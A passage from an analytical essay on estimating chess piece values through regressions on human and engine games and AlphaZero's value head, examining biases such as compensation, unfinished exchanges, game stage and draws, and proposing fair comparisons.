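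One remedy is to leave out positions where compensation is likely. Kaufman used only positions where at least three pawns had left the board, because otherwise many would have come from well-known openings, where he presumed that any imbalance had something to offset it. Another remedy is to put q into the regression by adding terms for king safety, mobility and so on. This can remove too much, because a mobility term counts the mobility that the rook itself provides as well as any that the opponent got in exchange for it, and so takes over part of the rook's own value. Taking a piece off the board avoids this problem, because neither player chose to give it up.

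### Exchanges in progress

Pav's games come from 2013 and 2014. In each game, both players were rated at least 1200, had played at least 50 games in the preceding months and had at least five minutes each. Pav took one position at random from each game and fitted a logistic curve using the five material differences, the rating difference, and terms for playing White and having the move. The weights are in Elo points, like those from Pav's engine games.

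Some of these positions were in the middle of an exchange, with a recapture about to cancel the lead, and they pull the weights towards zero. As a rough remedy, Pav dropped every position in which the next move was a capture, and then also those with a capture on the move after that:

| Positions kept | Number | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen | Queen in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
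| All | 4,006,957 | 60.1 | 147 | 168 | 248 | 479 | 8.0 |
| No capture next | 3,008,797 | 67.6 | 195 | 214 | 311 | 650 | 9.6 |
| No capture in the next two half-moves | 2,506,200 | 69.5 | 199 | 219 | 316 | 656 | 9.4 |

Dropping a quarter of the positions raised the queen's weight by 36% and the pawn's by only 12%, so the queen went from 8.0 pawns to 9.6. A player who has lost a queen for good often resigns soon afterwards, whereas a one-pawn lead can last 50 moves. Positions with an extra queen are therefore probably more likely to come from the middle of a trade than positions with an extra pawn, which would explain why the queen's weight rose more.

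The stricter filter changed little, which suggests that the simple one catches most unfinished exchanges. Filtering also discards some positions where a player is about to benefit from extra material, because capturing pieces is one way players turn an advantage into a win. Pav mentions this problem and calls for a better filter. An engine could first play out all the captures, but it would need piece values to decide which captures were good, and those values might influence the result.

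Other researchers used different filters. Kaufman counted only imbalances that lasted for six half-moves. *Finding the value of pieces* drops positions just after a capture or a promotion. This removes the position after the first capture in a trade, where the material count is misleading, but also the one after the recapture, where it may be accurate again. Tomašev and colleagues mention no such filter. If they included positions in the middle of exchanges, AlphaZero's piece values are probably too low relative to the pawn, and a filter like Pav's would raise the queen's value of 9.5.

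### The stage of the game

Pav also grouped the positions by the number of half-moves already played. This version of the formula has separate terms for passed pawns, which are pawns that no enemy pawn can stop from promoting, because none stands ahead of them on the same file or a neighbouring one. The pawn's weight here is that of an ordinary pawn. Pav did the same for Chess960:

| Half-moves played | Pawn | Queen | Queen in pawns | Chess960: pawn | Chess960: queen | Chess960: queen in pawns |
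|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–19 | 22.9 | 379 | 16.6 | 46.8 | 559 | 11.9 |
| 30–39 | 52.5 | 590 | 11.2 | 66.7 | 652 | 9.8 |
| 50–59 | 69.4 | 700 | 10.1 | 81.2 | 761 | 9.4 |
| 70–79 | 85.5 | 800 | 9.4 | 91.8 | 846 | 9.2 |
| 90–99 | 91.9 | 778 | 8.5 | 93.4 | 811 | 8.7 |

In standard chess, the queen's weight doubles between the opening and the late endgame, but the pawn's weight quadruples, so the queen's value falls from about 16.6 pawns to 8.5. The rook's value falls from 7.6 pawns to 4.7, and the knight's from 4.2 to 2.9. No single set of values describes the whole game, and fitting all the positions together gives an average that depends on how many come from each stage.

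Part of the change must be real, because a pawn is worth more when fewer pieces remain to stop it. Compensation probably explains some of the rest. Many openings are gambits, in which a player offers a pawn for faster development, so a pawn deficit after 14 half-moves is often deliberate. Chess960 is a kind of test, since its shuffled starting positions make memorised gambits useless. Pav predicted lower piece values there but found higher ones. At 10 to 19 half-moves, the pawn was worth twice as much as in standard chess. By 90 to 99 half-moves the difference had almost disappeared, as one would expect if the openings caused it.

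Rating noise, another explanation Pav considers, can hardly account for the 24-point gap in the pawn's weight. The players' ratings seemed less noisy in the Chess960 data, which might have affected the weights, but correcting for this noise in standard chess moved the pawn's weight by less than two points. The Chess960 games also run up to 2025, and the players may have differed in other ways.

Pav's engine experiment also suggests this. Stockfish played games that started with pieces missing, so neither side had received anything in return for its missing pawns. In these games, a pawn was worth 93 points and a queen 460. The pawn's weight is four times as high as in the human games at 10 to 19 half-moves, while the queen's is only about 20% higher. Pav was surprised by the high engine values and lists possible reasons, including how imbalances arise in human games, unfinished exchanges,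 and Stockfish's greater skill at using extra material.

Grouping positions by stage introduces a bias of its own, because the late groups contain only games that were still going. A player who falls a rook behind on move 20 has often lost by move 40, so in many of the positions with an extra rook on move 45, the opponent had some reason to play on. Pav also fitted the weights separately for the first, middle and last third of each game. Players cannot use these values during a game because they don't know how long it will last.

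In *Comments on piece values*, ubdip found much smaller changes in engine games. The queen was worth 9.76 pawns with more than 16 pieces on the board and 9.29 with fewer, while the rook rose from 4.01 to 4.65. A typical game has more than 16 pieces for a long time, so this split would hide most of what happens in the opening.

AlphaZero's games are long, so its positions probably include far more endgames than Pav's sample. The median game lasted 136 half-moves in AlphaZero's slower classical games, against 63 in Pav's sample. If AlphaZero's piece values follow the human pattern, the long games should have lowered them relative to the pawn. Weighting the positions so that each stage of the game counts equally would allow a fairer comparison with human games, but reporting separate piece values for each stage would be better.

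### Passed pawns and the low values in Bååth's regression

An average over all pawns includes those about to become queens. With separate terms for passed pawns, Pav's weight for an ordinary pawn fell from 67.6 points to 56.1. A passed pawn was worth 47.5 points more than an ordinary pawn on the fifth rank, 93.7 more on the sixth, and 140 more on the seventh, one step from promotion. A passed pawn on the seventh rank was therefore worth 196 points, almost exactly as much as a knight.

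Changing the definition of a pawn can add a whole pawn to the rook's value. The queen's own weight rose only from 650 to 658, but dividing by the lower pawn weight raised its value from 9.6 pawns to 11.7. The rook's value rose from 4.6 pawns to 5.63, which is coincidentally the exact value reported for AlphaZero.

*Big Data and Chess Follow-up* (Bååth, 2015) revisits an earlier regression that gave surprisingly low piece values. Bååth had fitted a logistic curve to a million positions from a database of games between mostly strong players, and the queen was worth only about four pawns. One suggested explanation was that strong players can often win an endgame with a single extra pawn. A reader, Marijn Schouten, thought the pawn was overvalued because the average included pawns that would promote, and argued that no other piece's value depends so heavily on where it stands.

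Pav's figures suggest how much this could explain. Counting passed pawns separately lowered the value of the ordinary pawn by 17%, which raises the other pieces by about a fifth relative to it. Removing unfinished exchanges, a step Bååth does not mention, raised the queen's value by another fifth in Pav's data. Together, these corrections would raise a queen from four pawns to a little under six.

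Bååth's treatment of draws may have had a larger effect. The regression used only wins and losses and discarded every drawn game, and draws are most common when a player has only a small advantage. In the invented results used earlier, 640 of the 1,000 positions with an extra pawn led to draws, against 80 of the 1,000 with an extra rook. A logistic curve gives these weights:

| Treatment of draws | Pawn | Rook | Rook in pawns |
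|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win | 0.49 | 2.75 | 5.6 |
| Left out | 1.61 | 3.81 | 2.4 |

If the draws are left out, the player with an extra pawn has 300 wins and 60 losses, and appears to win five games out of six. The rook's value in pawns falls by more than half, although the games are the same. Pav avoids this by treating each game as two coin tosses, with a draw counted as one success and one failure. Tomašev and colleagues also kept the draws.

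However, leaving out draws cannot be the whole explanation. In a follow-up, Bååth divided the games into stages and found that the values between moves 50 and 60 nearly reached 1-3-3-5-9, apparently still without the drawn games. In the first ten moves, losing a rook was even associated with a slightly better chance of winning, which Bååth thought a couple of games with rook sacrifices might have caused.

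Pieces gained value relative to the pawn as the game went on in Bååth's data, but lost value in Pav's. Unfinished exchanges may explain the difference. They lower the values of pieces more than those of pawns, and they become rarer once most of the pieces are off the board. Pav filtered many of them out. Refitting Bååth's positions with the draws included and the exchanges removed would show how much each contributed.

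### Skill and noisy ratings

In Pav's causal diagram, the players' skill affects the result both directly and through the position. The resulting bias normally raises the weights. It would leave the ratios between them unchanged only if skill contributed equally to winning a pawn and winning a queen.

Adding the players' ratings to the regression reduces the bias, but a rating is only an estimate of skill. In a regression on ratings alone, Pav found that a rating difference had only 85% of the effect the rating formula implies, which is typical when a measurement is noisy. Pav estimated that the error in the rating difference between two players had a standard deviation of about 58 points.

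To correct for it, Pav used simulation extrapolation. The researcher adds more noise to the ratings, refits the formula each time, and records how the weights change. Extending the resulting curve backwards gives an estimate of the weights without noise. In tests on artificial data with known weights, the estimates were within 1% of the correct values.

In the real data, correcting for noise in the ratings raised the weight of the rating difference from 0.80 to 0.94 but hardly changed the piece weights. The pawn's weight went from 69.3 to 67.6, the knight's from 196.8 to 195 and the queen's from 651.8 to 650. Noise in the ratings is therefore a minor problem. The total effect of skill is unknown, because Pav does not report a fit without ratings.

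Ratings also don't capture skill in particular kinds of position. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026) studied 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 put within ten centipawns of equality. Park calculated the expected score in each game from the players' ratings, using a curve fitted to Lichess results because the textbook Elo formula is inaccurate there. For example, when ratings are equal, White scores 51.5%, not the 50% the formula predicts. After this adjustment, many positions still favoured one side, typically by about two percentage points. Positions that favoured White in one group of accounts tended to favour White in a separate group.

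Park cannot tell whether such a position is harder for one side to play or whether the people who choose it know it unusually well. The same doubt applies to material. A player who offers a gambit has probably studied it, and the opponent may never have seen it, so the gambit does better than the pawn count and the ratings predict. Park concludes that observed games cannot separate these explanations, and plans an experiment that randomly assigns players to both sides of a position.

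Self-play removes almost all difference in skill between the two sides, since the same network plays both, but the general level of play still affects the weights. *How some common material imbalances affect your win-rate*, a Lichess blog post based on 100 million games, found that most material advantages helped weak and strong players about equally. One exception was a pair of minor pieces against a rook. Players rated between 1000 and 1200 were only about 8% more likely to win with the two minor pieces, while those above 2200 were 35% more likely. Weights fitted to each group's games would therefore correctly give rooks a higher value relative to minor pieces among beginners than among experts.

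### Pieces that come and go together

A regression can separate the values of two pieces only if their counts vary independently. Suppose that, in some set of games, a player has an extra rook exactly when the opponent has an extra bishop. The regression could then estimate how much more a rook is worth than a bishop, but not the value of either piece alone, because adding 1 to both weights would leave every forecast unchanged. Real games are less extreme, but strong players often trade a rook for a bishop and are rarely a full rook ahead, so errors in the two weights tend to be linked.

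Unlike compensation, this distortion has no typical direction. It makes the weights unstable, especially in small samples. In the forum discussion of Medvedev's regression, a member called Ajedrecista ran the same program on the games of 234 well-known players. For Paul Morphy, with 211 games, the knight came out at −2.28 pawns and the queen at 15.57. For Philidor, with six games, the rook came out at −8.37. Even among players with more than a thousand games each, the queen ranged from 4.85 to 10.87 pawns. These weights are therefore weak evidence of whether one grandmaster values queens more than another.

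More games improve the estimates, particularly games with unusual imbalances. Pav points out that linked errors also affect comparisons in large samples. If a fit tends to overestimate bishops whenever it underestimates knights, the gap between them is less certain than the margin of error for each piece suggests. Refitting the formula to many random selections of games and recording the gap each time shows how uncertain it is.

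### Four million games and a misleading margin of error

Positions from the same game share one result, so treating them as independent makes the weights look far more precise than they are. Using every position also gives long games more influence than short ones. Pav used only one position per game in each fit. Park kept several but calculated the margins of error by groups of related positions and gave less weight to repeated games by the same account. Pav's two coin tosses per game also overstate precision, because the program counts twice as many results as there are and reports standard errors that are too small by a factor of √2.

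Correct margins of error can also mislead, because they show how much an estimate would vary with another sample of the same kind but don't account for the choice of filter, game stage or players. Pav refitted the formula to 100 random resamples and got a 95% confidence interval for the queen of 644.7 to 653.1 points. Removing the filter for captures lowered the estimate to 479, a change of about 40 times the interval's half-width. Pav stopped reporting intervals because they left out the effect of such choices.

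Corbit, in the same forum thread, shows how much the choice of games can matter. The program and the formula were the same each time:

| Games | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen | Rook as a share of the queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence chess | 1.63 | 2.04 | 3.07 | 6.98 | 44% |
| Players rated at least 2600 | 2.33 | 2.57 | 3.84 | 7.95 | 48% |
| Engines, fast games | 2.59 | 2.93 | 4.27 | 8.59 | 50% |
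| Engines, slower games | 2.62 | 3.00 | 4.37 | 8.86 | 49% |
| Top engine championship | 3.06 | 3.59 | 5.04 | 10.41 | 48% |

The queen's value ranges from 7.0 to 10.4 pawns, whereas the rook is always worth between 44% and 50% of a queen. Corbit concluded that the pawn's value is much harder to determine than the ratios between the other pieces. Correspondence players, who have days to think about each move, should be the least likely to give up a piece for nothing, and their games have the lowest piece values, which agrees with kbhearn's argument about compensation. But the championship engines also play extremely carefully, and their games have the highest values, so care alone cannot explain the differences in the table.

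Researchers should fit the weights several times, with different filters, stages and sets of games, and report the whole range. The published AlphaZero values come from a single fit for each rule set.

### Does the engine return its programmers' values?

When an engine with a built-in table of piece values plays the games, the regression might simply recover the table. An engine whose table values a rook at five pawns will trade accordingly, and those trades shape the games. This problem is less serious for engines like AlphaZero, which have no such table, and that is one reason Pav recommends them for this kind of study.

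The evidence suggests that an engine's own piece values usually have little effect on the weights recovered by outcome regression. Stockfish with a random evaluation had no piece values, yet ubdip still recovered the usual order from its games. Pacey (2015) quotes an experiment by the programmer H. G. Muller, in which an engine played an army with a queen against an army with a different strong piece, C. With the queen set at 9.5 and C at 9, the queen's side scored about 58%. When Muller raised C to 10, wrongly ranking it above the queen, the queen's side still scored 58%.

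Muller's explanation is that the same engine plays both sides, so both share the mistake. Whichever side has the supposedly better piece avoids trading it for the other. Both pieces therefore stay on the board for a long time, and the result depends on how much damage each one does. Muller (2023) adds that overrating a piece can even make it less effective, because it has to keep away from trades while the other piece can move freely. This would tend to bring the values of two similar pieces closer together.

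Extreme errors are one exception. An engine that values a pawn above a queen, for example, would quickly give up its queen for a pawn. Muller also avoids giving two different pieces exactly the same value, because neither side then has a reason to avoid trading one for the other. Pacey worries that if a program rates rooks and knights equally, the side with an extra rook may lose its advantage by swapping the rook for a knight. Many games that it should win would then end in draws, making the rook look too weak.

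Fitting a formula to an engine's evaluations, rather than to game results, leaves any errors in those evaluations uncorrected. For an old version of Stockfish, the regression would largely recover the numbers its developers had typed in, while for AlphaZero's v it recovers what the network learned, which is what the researcher wants to know. This is a problem only if the recovered weights are treated as independent evidence about chess.

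### Which methods have which problems

Value-head regression has a clear advantage over outcome regression because blunders later in a particular game don't distort it. If a player with an extra rook blunders 30 moves later and loses, outcome regression counts the loss against the rook, but v for the earlier position stays the same. The network has already learned to allow for typical mistakes. The recovered weights still depend on which positions the researcher chooses, and a formula with only piece counts still leaves out compensation, as felipehb's regression on evaluations suggests.

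Removing pieces from the board is the best way to deal with compensation, because the only compensation left is the side effects of a piece's absence. But this method has problems with saturation and unfamiliar positions, and its results depend on which positions the pieces are removed from. Pav removed them from the starting position, while Tang and colleagues removed them from positions throughout grandmaster games, so the two studies measured piece values at different stages of the game.

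| Source of distortion | Outcome regression | Value-head regression | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Yes | Yes | Largely avoided |
| Unfinished exchanges | Yes | Yes, since v can anticipate a recapture | Only in positions taken from games |
| Stage of the game | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Passed pawns counted as ordinary pawns | Yes | Yes | Yes, except from the starting position |
| Differences in skill | Yes in human games, hardly in self-play | Only through the choice of positions | No, if both sides are equally strong |
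| Leaving out draws | Yes | No | Only if it uses game results |
| Linked piece counts | Yes | Yes | No, if pieces are removed one at a time |
| Many positions from one game | Yes, they share a result | Less, since v changes during the game | Less, if it uses evaluations |
| Mistakes later in the game | Yes | No, apart from those v has learned to expect | Only if it uses game results |
| The engine's own piece values | Indirectly, through its choice of moves | Directly | Directly, if it uses evaluations |

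## When does a difference from the human scale mean something?

The largest difference between AlphaZero's piece values and the 1-3-3-5-9 scale is 0.63 of a pawn, for the rook. Different methods of estimating piece values disagree by far more than that, so this difference alone is weak evidence that AlphaZero values rooks differently than people do. A difference is more convincing if it persists when the method, positions and reference piece change, and if the engine trades pieces accordingly. AlphaZero's high rook value has passed only some of these tests. The bishop comes out higher than the knight under every method, but there are two possible explanations for this.

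### The estimates side by side

The table adds one engine to those already compared: Fairy-Stockfish, a relative of Stockfish that also plays chess variants. *Finding the value of pieces* used its games. The Lichess row and the row for games with missing pieces come from Pav, and the removal values come from Tang and colleagues.

| Source of the values (pawn = 1) | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
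|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human scale | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Kaufman, 1999 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 5 | 9.75 |
| AlphaZero's games | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Fairy-Stockfish's games | 3.16 | 3.28 | 4.93 | 9.82 |
| Lichess players' games | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 9.6 |
| Stockfish games with pieces missing | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Stockfish removal values | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |

In the five fitted rows, the rook's value ranges from 3.6 to 5.63 and the queen's from 4.9 to 9.82. The choice of method can therefore change the rook's value by two pawns and the queen's by almost five, but AlphaZero's values differ from the human scale by only 0.63 for the rook and 0.5 for the queen.

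Much of this spread comes from the last two rows, where researchers took pieces off the board and the values for the rook and queen came out strangely low. The three regressions on ordinary games give nearly the same value for the queen, all above 9. Kaufman's value is also above 9, so AlphaZero's 9.5 is well within the range of human opinion. The rook's value still varies by a whole pawn across the three regressions, and AlphaZero's value for it is the highest in the table.

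An unusual pawn value cannot fully explain AlphaZero's high rook value, because the rook is also high relative to the knight and the queen. AlphaZero's rook is worth 1.85 knights, compared with 1.67 on the human scale and between 1.54 and 1.60 for Kaufman, Fairy-Stockfish and the Lichess players. It is worth 59% of the queen, compared with 56% on the human scale and 48% to 51% for the other three.

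AlphaZero's long games might explain part of why its rook is worth as much as 1.85 knights, since rooks gain value relative to knights towards the endgame. In Pav's Lichess data, the rook rose from 1.42 knights at 20 to 29 half-moves to 1.64 at 90 to 99. It was still rising slowly at that point, but was far below 1.85.

A difference from the human scale could also be due to chance. The published values have no margins of error, but AlphaZero's other rule sets give a rough idea of the noise. Five of them leave the pieces' ordinary moves almost unchanged: the two castling rules, Pawn one square, Stalemate=win and Self-capture. Together with classical chess, they give rook values from 4.76 to 5.63, with an average of 5.25 and a standard deviation of 0.31. Some of that variation must come from the rules, so 0.31 probably overstates the noise. Even so, a rook with a true value of about 5.3 could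 easily be measured at 5.63 by chance.

### Bishops and knights

The bishop is worth more than the knight in all five fitted rows, by 0.12 to 0.28 pawns. It is also worth more under all ten of AlphaZero's rule sets, by the same range, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On the human scale the two pieces are equal. One natural interpretation is that engines have discovered that a bishop is better than a knight.

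Kaufman's finding that the bishop's advantage comes entirely from the pair suggests another explanation, since a formula that only counts pieces adds the pair's bonus to the bishop's weight. Consider positions in which one side has an extra bishop and the other an extra knight, and let *s* be the share of them in which the side with the extra bishop also has the pair. Then, roughly,

fitted gap = true gap + s × bonus

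With Kaufman's bonus of half a pawn for the bishop pair, AlphaZero's gap of 0.28 between bishop and knight would come entirely from the pair if *s* were 56%. If *s* were only 10%, the true gap between a single bishop and a knight would be 0.23.

In *Comments on piece values*, ubdip fitted the formula to Fairy-Stockfish games with and without a term for the pair:

| Pieces on the board | Term for the pair | Knight | Bishop | Gap | Bonus for the pair |
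|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 16 | No | 2.89 | 2.97 | 0.08 | – |
| More than 16 | Yes | 2.87 | 2.92 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| 16 or fewer | No | 2.90 | 2.99 | 0.09 | – |
| 16 or fewer | Yes | 2.89 | 2.92 | 0.03 | 0.63 |

The bonus agrees well with Kaufman's half a pawn, and with the extra term the single bishop and the knight are almost equal. This gives the explanation only limited support, because the gap was already small without the term and shrank by only 0.03 to 0.06, which implies that *s* was no more than 10%. If the same were true of AlphaZero's games, most of the gap of 0.28 would remain. Differences this small are also hard to trust, because ubdip's knight and bishop values both moved by 0.2 or more between fits.

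The games with missing pieces fit Kaufman's account better. A player who starts without a bishop also lacks the bishop pair. With eight pawns, Kaufman's 1999 values are 3.44 for a knight and 3.75 for a bishop plus the pair bonus (3.25 + 0.5), a gap of 0.31. Pav's gap was 0.26. Kaufman adds that the pair is worth less than half a pawn while most of the pawns are on the board, which would bring his gap closer to Pav's. These games therefore give no reason to think a single bishop is better than a knight.

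Both explanations may be partly right. In the emails about his engine tests, Kaufman wrote that the best settings gave the bishop pair a bonus of at least half a pawn and also included "a slightly higher value for bishop over knight".

McGrath and colleagues estimated AlphaZero's piece values from its value head with a regression that used only the five piece counts. Adding a term for the bishop pair would help to settle the question. They already had a suitable definition, since one of the concepts they probed for equals 1 when the player to move has a bishop on each colour and 0 otherwise.

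A more direct test would use positions in which one side has a single bishop, the other has a single knight, and everything else is level. If AlphaZero's bishop is itself worth 0.28 pawns more than a knight, the side with the bishop should do better in these positions too, but if the bishop pair explains the whole difference, the average result should be level. With the invented pawn weight of 0.245 used earlier and draws in 64% of games, a lead of 0.28 pawns raises the average result by about 0.07. About 300 independent games would be enough to distinguish that from zero, and 10,000 self-play games should include more than 300 with such positions.

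The positions should also be sorted by number of pawns. Kaufman found that a knight was very slightly better than a single bishop when each side had six or more pawns, but the bishop was better by about an eighth of a pawn when each side had four or fewer. AlphaZero's long games probably include many positions with few pawns, which could explain some of the gap.

### From ratios to exchanges

Piece values matter to a player mainly in exchanges, where small differences between scales can change which side of a trade looks better. On the human scale, a rook is worth the same as a bishop and two pawns, but on AlphaZero's values the rook is ahead, 5.63 to 5.33. A rook and a pawn are level with a knight and a bishop on the human scale, at 6 points each side, but ahead on AlphaZero's, 6.63 to 6.38.

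The number of extra pawns that would make a trade fair is easier to compare across scales:

| Values | Pawns with a bishop, against a rook | Pawns with a rook, against a knight and a bishop | Pawns with a queen, against two rooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human scale | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Kaufman, 1999 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| AlphaZero's games | 2.30 | 0.75 | 1.76 |
| Fairy-Stockfish's games | 1.65 | 1.51 | 0.04 |
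| Lichess players' games | 1.43 | 1.45 | −0.41 |

The minus sign means the queen is already ahead. In all three columns, AlphaZero is on the opposite side of the human scale from Kaufman, Fairy-Stockfish and the Lichess players. If AlphaZero's values are right, the human scale errs in the opposite direction from what the other estimates suggest. The removal values are implausible here, since they make a rook worth a bishop and a quarter of a pawn.

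The scales differ most clearly on the trade of a queen for two rooks, which is also the hardest trade to interpret. Adding two rook values assumes that the second rook is worth as much as the first, but Kaufman found that rooks and queens are partly redundant. In his statistics, a queen alone equaled two rooks when each side had at least two minor pieces.

The other pieces on the board can easily affect a piece's relative value more than the choice of scale does. According to Kaufman, a rook was worth about 1½ pawns more than a minor piece when all the queens and rooks were on the board, and slightly more than two pawns more once the queens and one pair of rooks were gone. The difference fell to 1.15 pawns when the side with the minor piece had both bishops. AlphaZero's difference of 2.30 is fairly close to Kaufman's for positions without queens, so it may partly reflect how many such positions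 its games contain.

Kaufman gives an example from the opening that many beginners play. By the seventh move White has given up a knight and a bishop for a rook and a pawn. Material is level on the human scale, and White is a quarter of a pawn ahead on AlphaZero's, but Kaufman considers Black a pawn and a quarter ahead. By his averages, a rook needs about two extra pawns to match two minor pieces when their owner has both bishops, as Black does here, and another quarter of a pawn while the queens and the other rooks remain. White has only one extra pawn. Kaufman adds that White is even worse off than that, because the players have not exchanged any pawns, which makes rooks less valuable than average. AlphaZero would presumably avoid this trade, even though its average values slightly favor White.

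One way to test such predictions is to play games. Nalls (2008), in *Piece Values*, did this for a chess variant with an extra piece, the archbishop, which moves like a bishop or a knight. One player started without an archbishop, and the other without a rook and a bishop. The player who kept the archbishop won two games at ten minutes per move. Nalls called the report inconclusive, and two games are far too few. *Estimating piece strength*, a post on a forum for chess programmers, argues that playing many games is the only reliable way to get piece values, because several theoretical formulas can fit the known values equally well.

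Match results would show which side of a trade is better for the engine. To find out whether the engine itself prefers that side, a researcher has to look at its choices:

1. Collect positions in which the player to move can exchange a rook for a bishop and one, two or three pawns, and in which the position afterwards is quiet.
2. Group them so that each group has the same number of queens, rooks and pawns, and the same side, if any, has the bishop pair.
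3. Record how often the engine makes the exchange, and how the value head rates the position after it compared with the position after the best alternative.
4. Find the number of pawns at which the engine is indifferent on average, interpolating between whole pawns as Kaufman did.

An engine that followed the human scale would be indifferent at two pawns, and one that followed AlphaZero's fitted values would be indifferent at 2.30. Strong players' choices in the same positions would give a human figure to compare with the engine's. Individual choices would also depend on tactics and piece placement, so each group would need many positions. The only evidence of this kind so far is the anecdotal report about AlphaZero's trades in Pawn-sideways chess.

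### How to make a fair comparison

The rows in the first table differ in the player, the positions, the formula and the treatment of exchanges in progress, so a gap between two rows could come from any of these. A comparison that isolated the player would go as follows:

1. **Use the same positions.** Take one quiet position with unequal material from each of many human games, and have the engine play both sides from there to the end. Pav suggests running self-play from Lichess positions in this way. Each position then has a human result and an engine result. Testing people on positions from the engine's games would be useful too, but much more expensive.
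2. **Use the same estimator.** Fit one formula to both sets of results, with the same link function, measure of error and treatment of draws. The human fit also needs a term for the difference in rating.
3. **Resample whole games.** Refit both sets of weights each time and record the difference between them, since that is the number in question. Duplicate positions should go first. Tang and colleagues split their data by game, but 6 to 8% of the positions in their test set still appeared in the training set, because different games shared the same opening.
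4. **Train the engine several times.** McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero from four random starting points and looked at its reply to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two of the networks gave one standard reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave it less than 8% and strongly preferred a different one. Openings affect which material imbalances arise, so one network's rook value may be peculiar to that network.
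5. **Use several reference pieces.** The pawn is a particularly unstable unit. Kaufman (2024), in *What Your Engine is Trying to Tell You*, notes that an extra pawn in an endgame may be easier to win with than an extra queen in the middlegame.
6. **Add terms for position.** Fit the formula with and without the bishop pair and passed pawns, and report both versions. Extra terms need more data, which is why ubdip added only the pair.
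7. **Test the method on known weights.** Take two copies of an engine that counts only material, with the rook at 5 in one and 5.63 in the other, and fit the formula to their evaluations after a short search. If the method cannot tell the copies apart, it cannot show that AlphaZero's rook differs from the human one.

Outcome regression needs a different check because an engine's own piece values have little effect on it. A researcher can take real positions, randomly generate a result for each using probabilities based on known weights, and see whether the regression recovers those weights.

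Carelessly changing the reference piece can easily hide an unusual value. *On the Value of Chess Squares* (Gupta, Maharaj and colleagues, 2023) quotes piece values from an earlier regression as 1, 3, 3.3, 4.6 and 8.9. The last four match the values from human Lichess games with the knight set to 3, but the pawn was worth 1.43 on that scale, so quoting it as 1 makes the whole set look conventional.

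The value-head regression by McGrath and colleagues meets several of these conditions, since it used a fixed set of positions and three training runs. The positions apparently came from human games, so fitting the same formula to the results of those games would give piece values from human play to compare with the network's. Both fits would have to use squared error and leave out positions with unfinished exchanges.

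### What the average leaves out

Even a fair comparison of averages gives little information about how an engine values a particular piece. Gupta and colleagues had Stockfish 16 evaluate the positions from more than 2,000 grandmaster games, then trained a small neural network to predict the evaluation from a single piece and its square. This gave them an estimated value for each combination of colour, piece and square. White knights had the lowest values in the corners a1 and h1, and their values rose as they moved towards the opponent's side. Pawns gained value after crossing the fourth rank, and edge pawns were generally weaker than central ones. Kaufman also rates edge pawns lower based on his statistics, at about 15% less than a normal pawn.

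Gupta and colleagues gave every piece in a position the evaluation of the whole position, so these numbers are not quite the values of pieces on squares. The value for a knight on f5 also reflects the player's other advantages, and players who are already attacking are more likely to get a knight there. The map shows where pieces tend to stand in good positions, which is useful to a student but does not isolate the knight's contribution.

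Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by predicting removal values. Their simplest model, a copy of the network by Gupta and colleagues, had an average error of about 78 centipawns. Making it larger or giving it more detail about the piece's square changed the error by less than one centipawn. Including the rest of the board in the input reduced the error by 16%, or by 13% for Magnus Carlsen's games. In one position, their model valued an attacking white knight on d6 at 703 centipawns and a misplaced black knight on g6 at 355.

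The same results could also support fixed scales. An error of 78 centipawns is only a tenth of a typical queen's removal value, though it is half of a pawn's. A piece's type and square already provide most of the information needed to predict its value, and using the whole board improves the prediction by only a sixth. Kaufman defends average values on practical grounds, arguing that players judge a position better when they start from an accurate count of the material and then ask whether each piece is better or worse than average.

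The opposing view is that a fixed scale misdescribes an evaluator that depends on context. The 16% probably underestimates how much context matters, since it measures only what one network learned, and that network's input did not include whose move it was. A more serious problem arises when someone uses the scale to compare two evaluators. Suppose evaluator A values a rook at 5 pawns everywhere, while evaluator B values it at 4 in closed positions and 6 in open ones. If half of the positions are open, both evaluators' rook values average 5, and the comparison misses a large difference. If 80% are open, B's average rises to 5.6, and B appears to value rooks more highly than A does, although only the mix of positions has changed.

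A fixed scale is well justified for choosing trades but much less so for describing an engine, because a different mixture of positions can produce a gap of about half a pawn. Researchers should therefore compare the rook's value within each kind of position, for example with and without queens. If AlphaZero's rook were worth more than on the human scale in both groups, the difference would probably be real. If it were worth more only when the groups were pooled, the mixture would be the likely cause.

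## Do the recovered weights show what the system is trying to achieve?

AlphaZero's training rewards only the result of the game, so its queen value of 9.5 describes how much a queen helps it win. Nobody could work out that reward from the piece values alone, because a system with a different reward can have the same piece values, and they change with the rules and the opponent even when the reward does not. Piece values are better evidence of a system's goals if a piece stops being useful but its value stays high even after further training.

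### Reward, value and weight

The reward is the number that training assigns at each step. For AlphaZero, it is zero until the game ends, and then it is the result. The value of a position, which v estimates, is the total reward a player can expect from there on. A piece's weight in a regression describes how v, or the result, tends to change with one more piece of that type.

The reward, the value and the surrogate model's prediction all differ when a player sacrifices the queen for a forced checkmate. The reward for the sacrifice is 0, but the value of the position is 1 because the win is certain. A surrogate model with AlphaZero's ratios and the invented pawn weight of 0.245 predicts −0.98, because players who are a queen behind nearly always lose. A player who wanted queens for their own sake would decline the sacrifice, but a regression on that player's games would probably also give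 the queen a large weight.

### The same pieces in other games

Pav fitted piece weights to Lichess games of standard chess and several variants. In Antichess, a player wins by having no legal move left, usually because all their pieces are gone. Captures are compulsory, and the king is an ordinary piece. In Atomic chess, the target is still the enemy king, but every capture causes an explosion that removes the captured piece, the capturing piece, and any pieces other than pawns on the surrounding squares.

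The weights are in Elo points. Pav again left out positions where the next move was a capture. The first two rows come from a formula with separate terms for passed pawns.

| Game | Positions | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 3,008,797 | 56.1 | 195 | 214 | 316 | 658 | – |
| Atomic chess | 1,510,059 | 21.8 | 41.4 | 55.0 | 106 | 222 | – |
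| Antichess | 1,589,198 | −49.3 | −37.8 | −58.4 | −51.0 | −66.8 | 2.0 |

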